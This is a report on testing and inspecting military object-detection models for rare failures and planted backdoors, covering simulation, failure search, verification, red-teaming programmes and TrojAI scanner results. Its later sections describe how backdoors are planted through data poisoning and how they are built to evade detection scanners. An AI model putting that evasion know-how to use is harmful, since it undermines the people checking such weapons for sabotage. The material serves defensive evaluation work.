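The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak, because a line of code often does one identifiable thing, while a network's output depends on many neurons acting together. If one image activates half the neurons and a second image activates the other half, two tests achieve 100 per cent coverage. Yet a network of only 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, and the two tests produce only two of them. A trigger could cause a wrong output by activating an untested combination of neurons, even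 if ordinary images have activated each of those neurons many times.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. To raise it, they took existing algorithms that alter images to fool a network and added a term that rewards more varied activations. Higher coverage went with fewer defects found, less natural-looking images, and outputs that favoured certain classes more heavily.

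The researchers studied test images that an algorithm had generated to raise neuron coverage, so a set of ordinary photographs with high coverage might not have the same faults. But if a programme office makes neuron coverage a contractual target, the contractor has an incentive to generate images the same way. High coverage is poor evidence that a model is safe, though very low coverage might still be a useful warning that a test set lacks variety.

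Richard and colleagues discuss several later measures for language models, including surprise adequacy, which measures how far a test input's activations are from those in training. They call the whole group, including combinatorial coverage, "imperfect and hard to interpret".

### Coverage in simulation

The number of combinations is less of an obstacle in simulation. If one simulated look takes a minute, the 777,600 combinations take 540 days on one computer and less than six days on 100. A team could also choose a random direction within each bin, which would solve much of the problem of wide bins.

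*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a DARPA-funded system in which a test engineer describes a scenario in ordinary language, a language model turns the description into simulator settings, and the software generates variations on the scenario. The researchers tried it on a simulated drone that searches an area and reports military assets such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 configurations, varying the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, how many civilians were nearby, and how close they were.

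The drone classified vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission, but it did badly at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even in the easy configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. A range test without civilians would have missed this problem. Because the failure was common, the team only needed to include the presence of civilians as a test factor to find it.

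Coverage is thin for anything rarer. Approach direction has four levels (north, east, south and west), so a 2-degree cone could easily lie between them. The drone sees more directions than that, because it flies back and forth over the search area and has to observe a target from several viewpoints before it acts, but we can't tell from the number of configurations which viewpoints those were. Diller and colleagues also list levels that make only 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations, and do not explain how they drew 215 unique configurations from them.

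They also rate each configuration's difficulty by its easiest factor. In their example for vehicle detection, light rain rates 20 out of 100. A flight in light rain and dense fog can then rate 20, the same as one in light rain and light fog. The rule stops a developer from claiming too much credit for a success, but it also lets a test suite include every difficulty level and still omit most of the hard combinations.

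The software can also replace the drone's object detector with perfect information from the simulator, to separate errors of reasoning from errors of vision. These runs are useful for testing decisions, but they cannot reveal a visual trigger, so a report on coverage should count them separately. A simulator can vary only what its makers have modelled. Diller and colleagues say they cannot measure the reliability of a hardware kill switch or physical resistance to tampering this way.

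For AI agents that assist commanders, even listing the conditions of use is difficult. These systems pursue a goal over many steps, choosing which databases to query and which tools to use. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents, looking for assumptions that such agents undermine. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent proposes two changes of task. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The second takes away the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force attacks. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignments" might test only the harmless one.

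In another case, an agent that monitors shipping decides which sensors to consult. If the testers change the weather, the agent may also switch sensors, so the testers no longer control its inputs and can't easily tell which change caused a different result. Richard and colleagues suggest making narrower claims, such as that the agent behaves acceptably within a bounded mission, and continuing to collect evidence after fielding. They relied on public documents and ran no experiments, inferring these problems mainly from the design of the agents and the testing methods. They don't cover ordinary object detectors on drones, but those can have bins that are too wide for the same reason.

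### Heat in the Mojave, July 2026

Some failures are easy to find once the tests include the right condition. From 20 to 29 July 2026, the US Army and four allies tried out more than 90 technologies and concepts at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. Nearly 10,000 troops took part in the exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 6, and a trained opposing force fought against them.

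The heat caused problems immediately. Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone, overheated if it hovered for long, so soldiers had to keep it moving while they searched for targets, according to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026). Anduril acknowledged the problem. Spider's Web's *Starlink przegrzał się na pustyni. Ratowali internet mokrą koszulką* (2026) reports that Starlink terminals also overheated and reduced their data rates, and that soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in icy water over the antennas. The Perimeter 8, a hybrid-electric drone with water cooling, worked day and night.

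If heat grounds a drone on half its flights, the chance that ten flights in that heat all go well is about one in a thousand. Unlike the failure in the running example, this one can be found with a small test suite, as long as the drone is flown somewhere hot.

Heat was a known concern before the exercise. The Army planned to see how its new command system would run in the desert, according to Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence to stress-test next-gen comms gear in sweltering Mojave Desert* (2026). An Anduril spokesman said the company's drone had already been tested in heat and cold, according to 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report on the exercise. Those earlier tests may have used lower temperatures or shorter flights, or they may have left out a combination such as hot air, direct sun and a long hover. We cannot tell which without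 the settings of those tests.

The exercise was not a designed experiment either, so the cause of a failure was sometimes unclear. According to 凤凰网, a drone from another company, Theiss, took ten minutes to take off after a long wait for its battery to charge. The company's founder said that three minutes was normal, and he pointed to untrained operators, faults in another firm's radio and possibly worn batteries, on drones more than three years old. Nobody varied these factors separately, so any of them could have caused the delay. The Army had also kept the manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage alone. This made the trial more realistic, but DefenseScoop reports that the companies then found it harder to distinguish operator error from malfunction.

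The exercise provided little coverage of object detector failures. According to 凤凰网, the soldiers flew in limited time windows, for at most half of the drones' maximum endurance, and without full autonomy or any AI assistance. DefenseScoop reported that some of the drones offered automatic target tracking, but that soldiers identified targets themselves from the video feed.

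## Searching for failures instead of sampling

In a search, the test team uses the result of each run to choose the next one, whereas it can list every run of a random or combinatorial suite before the first flight. If the truck-hunting drone's object detector gives a truck a score of 0.80 from one direction and 0.65 from ten degrees further round, the tester next tries angles further in that direction. A search can take hundreds or thousands of runs, so testers usually do it in simulation. The best-documented examples involve image classifiers, driverless cars and airliners, not weapons.

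### Optimising over pose and lighting

*ViewFool* (Dong et al., 2022) automated this kind of search for camera positions. The method first trains a neural radiance field (NeRF), a model that can render an object from new viewpoints, on ordinary photographs of the object from many sides. Six numbers describe the camera, three for rotation and three for position. The software draws a batch of viewpoints from a probability distribution, renders them, and runs the classifier on the images. It then shifts the distribution towards the viewpoints where the classifier did worst, and repeats. The search needs the classifier's outputs but not its parameters.

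The search tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

(average error over the distribution) + λ × (spread of the distribution),

where λ sets how much the spread counts. The second term has a practical purpose. Nobody can place a real camera at exactly one viewpoint, so a failure that needs one is hard to reproduce. But the same term steers the search towards broad failure regions, and it could easily pass over a 2-degree cone.

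Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, mapped the error of one standard classifier over two camera angles and found several separate peaks. The original method searches with a single-peaked distribution, so each search tends to settle on one error peak. Their version uses a distribution with several peaks and runs 160 times faster, partly because it uses a quicker kind of NeRF. They also found that viewpoints that cause errors on one object tend to cause them on others of the same class. If that holds for military vehicles, it would make sense to test a truck first at the angles that caused errors on another truck.

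Lighting adds at least two more numbers, for the position of the sun. However, a standard NeRF reproduces the light in the original photographs. If a team photographed its truck at noon, no search over that model will find a failure that occurs only when the sun is low. To find one, the team would need a 3D model that describes how each surface reflects light.

### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures occur only after a sequence of events, such as a gust of wind followed by a sharp turn. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the search as a loop. At each time step, a program called the solver chooses what the environment does next. The simulator applies that choice, runs the system under test, and outputs how likely the choice was and whether a failure has occurred. The solver converts this output into a reward and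 learns by trial and error to make choices that earn more reward.

The aim is to find the most likely failure, not just any failure. As *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) formulates it, the solver looks for the most probable series of events that ends in a set *E* of failure states. If each event's probability depends only on the current state, the solver maximises

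P(*a*₁) × P(*a*₂) × … × P(*a*ₜ), subject to the last state being in *E*.

Suppose the drone loses a truck after three gusts in a row, each with a 1 per cent chance, or after two sharp turns by the truck, each with a 5 per cent chance. Together, the three gusts have a probability of one in a million and the two turns one in 400, so a good solver will report the turns.

At first the solver finds no failures, so it needs other guidance. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the standard reward, in which a run that ends without a failure earns −*d*, where *d* is the miss distance. This could be how far apart two aircraft passed or, for the drone, how far the truck's score stayed above the confidence threshold.

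*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied this method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The researchers found several kinds of near mid-air collision in simulation and reported them to the developers. Their results became part of the certification case that RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted.

The same researchers also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, using a version of the search that looks for differences between two systems. A team that has just retrained an object detector could search in the same way for views that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

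### Importance sampling

Teams can use importance sampling to estimate how often a system fails, which they can't learn from finding its most likely failure alone. A team tests the conditions it suspects will cause failures far more often than they occur, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this.

Let P(*x*) be the probability of condition *x* in the distribution of interest, and let F(*x*) be 1 if the system fails there and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum of P(*x*)F(*x*) over all conditions. If the team draws its tests from another distribution Q, it can multiply and divide each term by Q(*x*):

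Σ P(*x*)F(*x*) = Σ Q(*x*) × [P(*x*)/Q(*x*)] × F(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over tests from Q, so from *n* tests the team can estimate

failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ)F(*x*ᵢ), where *w*(*x*) = P(*x*)/Q(*x*).

Now take the running example, with its 2-degree cone, low sun and close range. Suppose engineers suspect the roof marking and know to within 10 degrees where a camera has to be to read it. They spend 500 of 1,000 simulated looks inside that 10-degree cone, with a low sun and at close range. The other 500 are ordinary random looks. The suspect region contains 76 in 100,000 ordinary looks but half of these, so each failure there gets a weight of about 0.00152. The 2-degree cone fills 4 per cent of the 10-degree one, so about 20 looks fail, and the estimate is

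20 × 0.00152 / 1,000 ≈ 0.00003,

or 3 in 100,000, which is the correct rate. Random testing would need about 660,000 looks to produce 20 failures.

The engineers can also reuse the results. If the sun is low in half of all missions instead of a quarter, they double the weights of those 20 failures and get a failure rate of 6 in 100,000. But this works only if they know P, and there is no stable P for a condition that an opponent controls.

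The saving also applies only to the flaw they suspected. For flaws anywhere else, they have 500 ordinary looks, and even if all of these are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound no tighter than 0.6 per cent. If they had used all 1,000 looks in the suspect region, the estimate would not have covered any other flaw.

### The curse of rarity and the claims for driverless cars

For a driverless car in traffic, the dangerous region is too complicated to guess by hand, so researchers train a neural network to find it. But safety-critical events are so rare that learning about them often takes far more data. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) call this problem the curse of rarity and distinguish it from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which a problem has too many variables. The running example has only four variables (bearing, elevation, range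 and light), but a million random looks would include only about 30 failures for a network to learn from.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, dealt with this by removing the uneventful moments from the training data. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around a car at the right moments, then weighted the results to recover the crash rate in normal traffic. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same gain applied to RAND's 275 million miles, the distance would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

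The gain depends on how well the designers can predict the car's behaviour. They usually plan such tests with a surrogate, a simplified model of the car, and waste tests wherever the two behave differently. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) therefore concentrates the learning on situations where they differ most.

These speed-ups are plausible for crashes between vehicles, because engineers already know that the variables that matter are the positions, speeds and manoeuvres of nearby cars. They are not evidence that a search would find an unknown visual trigger 1,000 times faster, because simulated drivers can brake or change lanes but can't change how objects look, such as the colour of a roof.

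### What the simulator and the search space have to contain

| Method | What it produces | What it needs besides a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Pose search | Views in which the model does badly | A score that worsens as failure nears |
| Adaptive stress testing | The likeliest series of events that ends in failure | A similar score, and the probability of each event |
| Importance sampling | An estimate of the failure rate | The probability of each condition, and a good guess at where failures lie |

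If a simulator shows a failure that no real truck would cause, the team can find out with a flight or two from that angle. Leaving out a real failure is a more serious error, because nothing prompts anyone to check. A half-metre marking is only two pixels long at 200 metres in the drone's shrunken frame, so a slightly blurred 3D model could lose it. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) lists the gap between simulation and reality among the main unsolved problems in this field, along with the cost of computing.

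The search space also has to contain whatever triggers the failure. A search that varies only six camera numbers will never add a marking to the roof. Rahmani and colleagues recommend combining data with what they call knowledge-driven methods, in which experts propose dangerous situations that appear in no dataset. For the drone, someone would have to suggest roof markings before the software could vary them.

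### Why a sharp boundary defeats a search

Suppose the sun is low, the range is close, and the marking is already on the roof. Suppose also that the truck's score falls steadily from 0.8 at 20 degrees from the centre of the 2-degree failure cone to 0.5 at the cone's edge. Forty-nine random looks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one within 20 degrees of the centre. The tester sees a score below 0.8 there and moves toward lower scores until reaching the cone, which might take another 30 looks. This search takes about 80 looks in total, whereas random sampling would need about 4,900 for the same chance of hitting the cone.

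If the score instead stays at 0.8 up to the edge of the cone, the first 49 looks will probably all return 0.8. The tester then has no reason to prefer one direction over another, and the search does no better than random sampling.

Many accidental flaws make performance worsen gradually as conditions approach the point of failure, so a search can follow the decline. The pose searches work only because some views are slightly worse than others. Haze and distance usually degrade performance gradually too, but glint does not.

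A backdoor can have a much sharper boundary, particularly between inputs that count as the trigger and inputs that don't. A tester who tried the red version of Ma and colleagues' T-shirt would have seen no sign that blue was worth trying. If 479 of the 480 combinations in the painted-polygon example score the same as a plain roof, the search cannot rank those 479.

The boundary is gradual in some respects, though. Zhang and colleagues' printed patterns worked less often as the camera moved further from the front, so once the right pattern is in the scene, a search over angles may have a gradient to follow. Testers with access to the model's parameters can also look for a gradient inside the network. One such method is trigger inversion, which works back from a model to a possible trigger.

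*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) studies searches that have no hints about how close they are to a failure. If the solver earns a reward only at the moment of failure, it may never find one. Adding a reward for likely events can make this worse, because the solver may learn to choose only likely events, none of which cause a failure. The go-explore algorithm stores the situations it has reached and explores further from them. In a simulation of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car, it found failures without using the distance between the two, in scenarios that other methods could not solve. This result is encouraging for finding failures that build up over several steps, but a trigger that works in a single image has no intermediate steps for the algorithm to store.

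### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a set instead of testing inputs one at a time, so it does not need a slope. The statement might be "for every image in the set *X*, the truck's score stays above 0.5". *X* is most often one photograph together with every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel.

A simple way to do this is to calculate the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, 2*a* − *b*), where *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The software passes such ranges from layer to layer. If the lowest possible score for the truck is above 0.5, the proof is complete.

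The ranges usually become too wide after a few layers, because the calculation allows combinations of values that can't occur together. The software then splits the problem into cases, such as one where a neuron is active and one where it isn't, and bounds each case more tightly. The number of cases can double with every split, so the tool may run out of time before it proves the statement or finds an image that violates it.

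Developers compare these tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Its problems have ranged from collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. As a rough guide for 2025–2026, the tools can settle many useful questions about networks with up to a few million parameters, but only narrow questions about larger ones. The limit is not exact, because the network's design and the size of *X* matter as much as the number of parameters. The smallest version of YOLOv8 is within that range, with about 3 million parameters, but a 640-by-640-pixel image gives it 1.2 million input numbers.

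### Can a camera angle or a marking be written as a set?

A small marking is well suited to verification because it changes few pixels. From directly above at 200 metres, the truck's roof is about 30 pixels long and 11 wide in the shrunken frame, and a half-metre marking touches at most three pixels in each direction. The set to verify consists of all images in which one 3 × 3 block has any colours, so only 27 numbers can vary. The block has 252 possible positions on the roof, each needing its own proof. If a tool completed all 252 proofs, no marking of that size could hide the truck in that photograph, whether by exploiting an accidental weakness or a planted one.

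The result would apply only to that photograph. A photograph from another angle or at closer range, where the marking covers more pixels, would need new proofs.

A range of camera angles is harder to write as a set of images. As the camera moves around the truck, pixels at the truck's edges change from truck to sand. A set that lets all those pixels vary independently includes a huge number of images that no camera could take, and the proof may fail because of one of them. Splitting the range into pieces helps, but the pieces must be very small. At 200 metres, a turn of one degree moves each end of the truck by about a quarter of a pixel. If truck and sand differ by 100 of the 255 brightness levels, an edge pixel changes by about 26 levels. To keep every pixel within 2 levels of a central image, each piece can be only about 0.15 degrees wide, and the dome above the truck needs roughly 900,000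 pieces.

Engineers can instead treat the renderer as part of the network and the camera angles as its inputs. The proof then has to cover only a range for each of two angles, but it applies to the renderer's pictures, not to photographs of real trucks.

Ruan and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee called ViewRS. It adds random noise to the viewpoint, classifies the resulting views, and takes a vote. In the standard form of this method, if the winning label gets a share *p* of the votes and the noise has standard deviation σ, the vote cannot change within a radius of

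σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee covers the result of the vote, not the network's answer for any single view. Suppose σ is 5 degrees and the network fails throughout a 2-degree cone but nowhere else. Even with the camera at the centre of the cone, only about 8 per cent of the noisy views fall inside it. The other 92 per cent vote for the correct label, which gives a guaranteed radius of about 7 degrees. The guarantee is correct, but a drone that uses the network directly will still fail at that view. To use the vote itself, the drone would have to see each truck from many nearby directions before it decided.

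### DARPA's SABER programme

Through its SABER programme, the US military research agency DARPA is trying to build a model red team for AI, a group that plays the attacker and looks for such weaknesses in the field. According to *SABER*, the programme's public summary, the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings.

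Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, set out the plan in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The red team first attacks a self-driving off-road vehicle to try to lower its average speed, then attacks a drone with rotors to try to make its missions fail. Each exercise has four rounds over nine months. The long-term goal is a software agent that recommends which attacks to try, so the team doesn't have to choose at random.

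The programme scores the red team by

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C),

where T and C are the time and cost of preparing an attack, the θs are weights that add up to one, and P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If an attack halves the ground vehicle's speed, P is 0.5. The team aims to raise R by 40 per cent by the last round. (For the drone, Bastian's slides put the mission failure rate on top of the fraction. Taken literally, a stronger attack would then lower the score, so he presumably meant the success rate under attack.)

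These are averages, but a failure that occurs only under a rare condition can still affect them because the red team can create that condition on purpose. The red team has less control over the direction from which a vehicle approaches. Bastian notes that the ground vehicle follows predictable paths while the drone can approach from any side, so a marking that works from only one angle would probably score poorly against the drone.

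The red team will also work with different amounts of information about its target, from full access to almost none, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Comparing those results would show how much access to the model helps a search. The programme covers small models that classify or detect things, not large language models. It assesses weaknesses and reports them to the developers, but does not build defences.

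No results from SABER are public. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning, then nine months on ground vehicles, then exercises with drones. If this schedule began in February 2026, the drone exercises would begin around March 2027. Detailed results may never appear, because the programme is classified Secret and DARPA has to approve any publication.

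## What inspection of the model and its training data can find

Tests and searches run the model on images, so they can find a trigger only if one of those images contains it. A reviewer can also examine the trained model and its training data without seeing the trigger. This inspection is most useful against backdoors, whose triggers may never appear at a test range.

### Reading the code and the weights

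A careful reviewer could find a backdoor that a programmer hid in ordinary software, because the code would contain a rule such as "if the roof has this marking, label the truck a bus". An object detector's code multiplies and adds numbers in the same way whether or not the model has a backdoor. The backdoor is in the weights, the millions of parameters that training adjusts, and usually no single weight corresponds to anything a person could name.

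Comparing a suspect model's weights with those of a clean model seldom helps, because two networks trained separately on the same images have very different weights. An attacker can also reorder the neurons in a layer without changing any output, and 64 neurons have about 10⁸⁹ possible orders. The comparison helps more if the suspect model began as a copy of a public one, since a reviewer can then subtract the original weights and study what changed. In the final report on TrojAI, Reese and colleagues write that this made backdoors significantly easier to find.

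Code review can still catch some attacks. A few backdoors are built into the network's architecture, for example in a malicious pooling layer, and some models in public repositories have contained ordinary malicious code.

### Data audits and provenance records

In a data audit, reviewers check the training images and their labels. IARPA's *TrojAI* programme page gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. If an attacker created this backdoor by relabelling photographs of soldiers as "civilian", a reviewer who sees one may notice the error.

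The chance of finding a poisoned image in a random sample of the training data depends on how many there are. If 100 out of 100,000 images are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With only five poisoned images, the chance is 5 per cent. Reese and colleagues report that attackers have succeeded in some settings by poisoning as little as 0.005 per cent of the training data, which would be five images here, but they don't say that this works on object detectors.

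Some attacks would go undetected even if someone checked every training image. In clean-label poisoning, all the labels are correct and no image looks suspicious. An attacker who can edit the model's weights directly doesn't need to change the training data.

Provenance records document where each image, label and pretrained model came from, and who has changed it since. They often include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Hashes would help against an attack that the security researcher Will Pearce described in 2023, according to Reese and colleagues. Large public datasets are often spread over many web domains, some of which expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and supply different images to anyone who later downloads the dataset. A hash recorded when the dataset was assembled would expose the swap, but not an image that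 was already poisoned.

Records are also less effective against insiders, whose changes may look like authorised work. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that a ByteDance intern sabotaged a model's training by altering code.

IARPA considers vast crowdsourced datasets "impractical to secure or monitor", and its TrojAI program concentrated on finished models. An armed force may control its own aerial images better than a company controls pictures from the web. But if its developers start from a public pretrained network, they also need to know how others trained it.

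### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces that a backdoor leaves in the weights:

1. The analyst collects or trains many models of the same type, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. Software summarises each layer of each model in a few numbers, such as its smallest, largest and average weight. It may also compute singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. None of these numbers depends on the order of the neurons.
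3. A classifier learns which combinations of numbers distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones.
4. The analyst computes the same numbers for the suspect model, and the classifier estimates the probability that it has a backdoor.

A simpler version, from a team at the University of California San Diego, uses only the last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger makes the model assign every object to one class, that class has to accept a much wider range of features than the others, and positive weights accumulate in its row. The analyst adds up each row and checks whether the largest sum is an outlier by computing

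Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

If five classes have sums of 4.1, 4.3, 4.4, 4.6 and 7.9, Q is 3.3/3.8, or 0.87. With five values, chance alone seldom produces a Q above about 0.7, so the fifth class is suspect. A trigger that works on only one class of vehicle would probably produce a weaker signal, because the target class then accepts fewer additional inputs.

Weight analysis is fast and does not require running the suspect model on any images. However, it becomes less accurate as models grow, because a large network has spare capacity and a backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes to its weights. It also gives the analyst only a score, with no trigger to show the contractor or test at the range.

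### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a wrong output to a pattern that would cause it. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether any small marking makes the model label trucks as buses. The software takes clean photographs of trucks and adds the same random patch to each. It calculates how the score for "bus" would change if each pixel in the patch changed slightly, adjusts the pixels to raise that score, and repeats. It also tries to keep the patch small. A common version minimises

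(average error in producing the label "bus") + λ × (size of the patch),

where λ sets how much size counts. A large enough patch will fool any model, since it could simply be a picture of a bus. But if a tiny patch changes the label of nearly every truck, the model may well have a backdoor. The software then does the same for every other pair of classes. With 20 classes there are 380 pairs.

Object detectors take much longer to scan, because each image has many possible boxes and a trigger could affect any of them. According to Reese and colleagues, existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model in one TrojAI round, where the limit was ten minutes. A team from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts built a scanner, ODSCAN, that takes a few hundred seconds. It briefly optimises a patch against all the boxes at once, then continues only with those whose score for the target label stands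 out. In the team's own tests on 594 models, ODSCAN averaged 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for scanners adapted from image classification.

The patch that the software recovers may look quite unlike the real trigger. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition in which teams examined small image classifiers known to have backdoors. For 98.6 per cent of the models, the best team correctly named the label that the backdoor produced. The best result for outlining the trigger was an overlap of only 28.4 per cent (the area shared by the true and predicted outlines, divided by the total area they cover). TrojAI's evaluators also often recovered the planted label in the patch search described earlier.

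This is still useful to a test team. If inversion suggests that something makes the model classify trucks as buses, the team knows which error to look for, even if it doesn't yet know what to paint on a truck's roof to cause it.

Trigger inversion follows a slope, so it has the same weakness as the searches in the previous section. A team at Indiana University found that it works well partly because most backdoored models behave smoothly around inputs with the trigger. The team then built backdoors without this property that evaded scanners that follow the slope, so scanners do best against attackers who haven't tried to evade them.

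### ROC-AUC and what TrojAI's scanners achieved

A scanner gives each model a score, and the analyst chooses a threshold above which a model counts as poisoned. A lower threshold catches more poisoned models but causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of poisoned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under that curve, called ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scanner gets 1.

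Suppose three poisoned models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a poisoned model with a clean one, and the poisoned model scores higher in five of them, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

These are the best trigger inversion results that Reese and colleagues list for TrojAI's vision rounds:

| Round | Type of model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 |
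| August 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 |
| December 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.92 |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.93 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93 |

Some other entries did better in September 2022, and one team's averaged 0.96. Weight analysis reached 0.99 in several rounds on malware and game-playing models, but only 0.75 on the object detectors from February 2023.

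The second of the two rounds on object detectors was harder than the first. The first used one dataset and two model designs, and 70 entries from ten teams met the evaluators' standard for further analysis. The second used more varied data and designs, and only one team met the standard. Under a relaxed standard, the qualifying entries from the next two teams averaged 0.76 and 0.72. A military object detector trained on unusual images probably resembles the models in the second round more than those in the first.

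The scanners were also less accurate on some of the triggers that matter most for a weapon. In the August 2022 round, they classified 67 per cent of models correctly when the trigger changed an object's label, and 89 per cent of the other models. Among the image classifiers of September 2022, local patches were harder to detect than colour filters over the whole image. When a poisoned model had no filter trigger, the scanners' accuracy dropped by more than 20 per cent.

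### False alarms

Small patches can also exploit natural vulnerabilities in a clean model. Reese and colleagues note that such patches can succeed more than half the time on clean object detectors, while the patches that ODSCAN recovers from poisoned detectors often succeed only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Because these success rates overlap, ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in the wrong boxes.

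Another tool, Ex-Ray, compares the internal features that a recovered trigger changes with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely match, it treats the trigger as natural rather than as a sign of sabotage. For example, if two people differ only in their noses, swapping the noses in their photographs will swap their identities even in a model that no one has sabotaged. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of other scanners by 2 to 41 per cent. A natural trigger can still hide a truck from the model, so a test team should keep the patch even after ruling out sabotage.

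False alarms are a bigger problem when backdoors are rare. Nearly half of the models in ODSCAN's tests had one, but the share among real suppliers' models is presumably far lower. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a scanner has a ROC-AUC of 0.93. If its scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5 per cent of clean models will catch about 67 per cent of backdoored ones. Out of 1,000 models, the scanner will flag about 7 backdoored models and 50 clean ones, so about one alarm in eight will be real.

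If the scanner does not flag a model, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from 1 per cent to about 0.35 per cent. This reduction is modest, but larger than test runs without the trigger can provide. The calculation assumes that the attacker's backdoor resembles the ones used to measure the scanner's accuracy.

### Overfitting and combined scanners

That assumption often failed even between TrojAI's own rounds. The evaluators ran scanners from the second, third and fourth rounds, which all covered image classification, on the models from all three. One team's entries did well on the third round, for which they were built, but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's scanners became more general over time, and its fourth-round entries also did well on the second round and reasonably on the third. Within the fourth round, some of this team's early entries did very well on the models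 released for training but poorly on the hidden ones, a typical sign of overfitting.

NIST's *Results*, the documentation for the TrojAI leaderboard, warns that the scores describe performance only on the dataset tested, not a scanner's general quality. A buyer should therefore ask how well a scanner does on models like the one being bought. The developer can measure this by training copies of the model, some clean and some with known backdoors, and running the scanner on them. Training the copies is affordable for a small object detector.

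Combining scanners can help if they make different mistakes. The evaluators combined entries from nine rounds in two ways and measured cross-entropy, an error score that heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.69. On hidden models in the third round, the better combination scored 0.17, while the best single scanner scored 0.29. But in the second round, one combination scored 0.72, worse than always answering "50 per cent", while the best single scanner scored 0.38. At least one of the two combinations beat the best single scanner on hidden models in five of the nine rounds.

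Reese and colleagues suspect that the combinations overfitted, partly because the scanners were so similar. Within each round, the average correlation between two scanners' outputs was between 0.68 and 0.87, and some pairs were almost identical. A second analysis, using a different method, found that combining scanners from several teams was particularly useful. One team's entries are often small revisions of each other, so this is plausible. For inspecting a weapon's model, two scanners built on different principles would probably be more useful than ten versions of the best one.

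### Backdoors that are less reliable or built to evade

Reese and colleagues also tested scanners on language models whose backdoors were less reliable than most of TrojAI's. In one round, the median loss of ROC-AUC was under 0.05, but in another, some scanners fell from perfect scores to near chance. These figures don't apply directly to object detectors, which differ too much from language models, but they suggest that an attacker may be able to avoid some scanners by accepting a trigger that fails more often.

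Mazeika and colleagues ran a competition in which teams built poisoned networks that were meant to look clean. The standard scanners did no better than chance on the best entries. The organisers then used one of the top methods to make 1,000 new networks, half of them poisoned, and asked other teams to identify the poisoned ones. Three well-known scanners scored between 0.49 and 0.60, while the two best entries scored 1.00. A backdoor can therefore evade every standard scanner and still leave clear traces that a new one can detect. But the networks were small, and the detection teams could learn from labelled examples of similar networks, whereas a defender facing a real attacker would have no examples of that attacker's method.

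### The undetectability theorem

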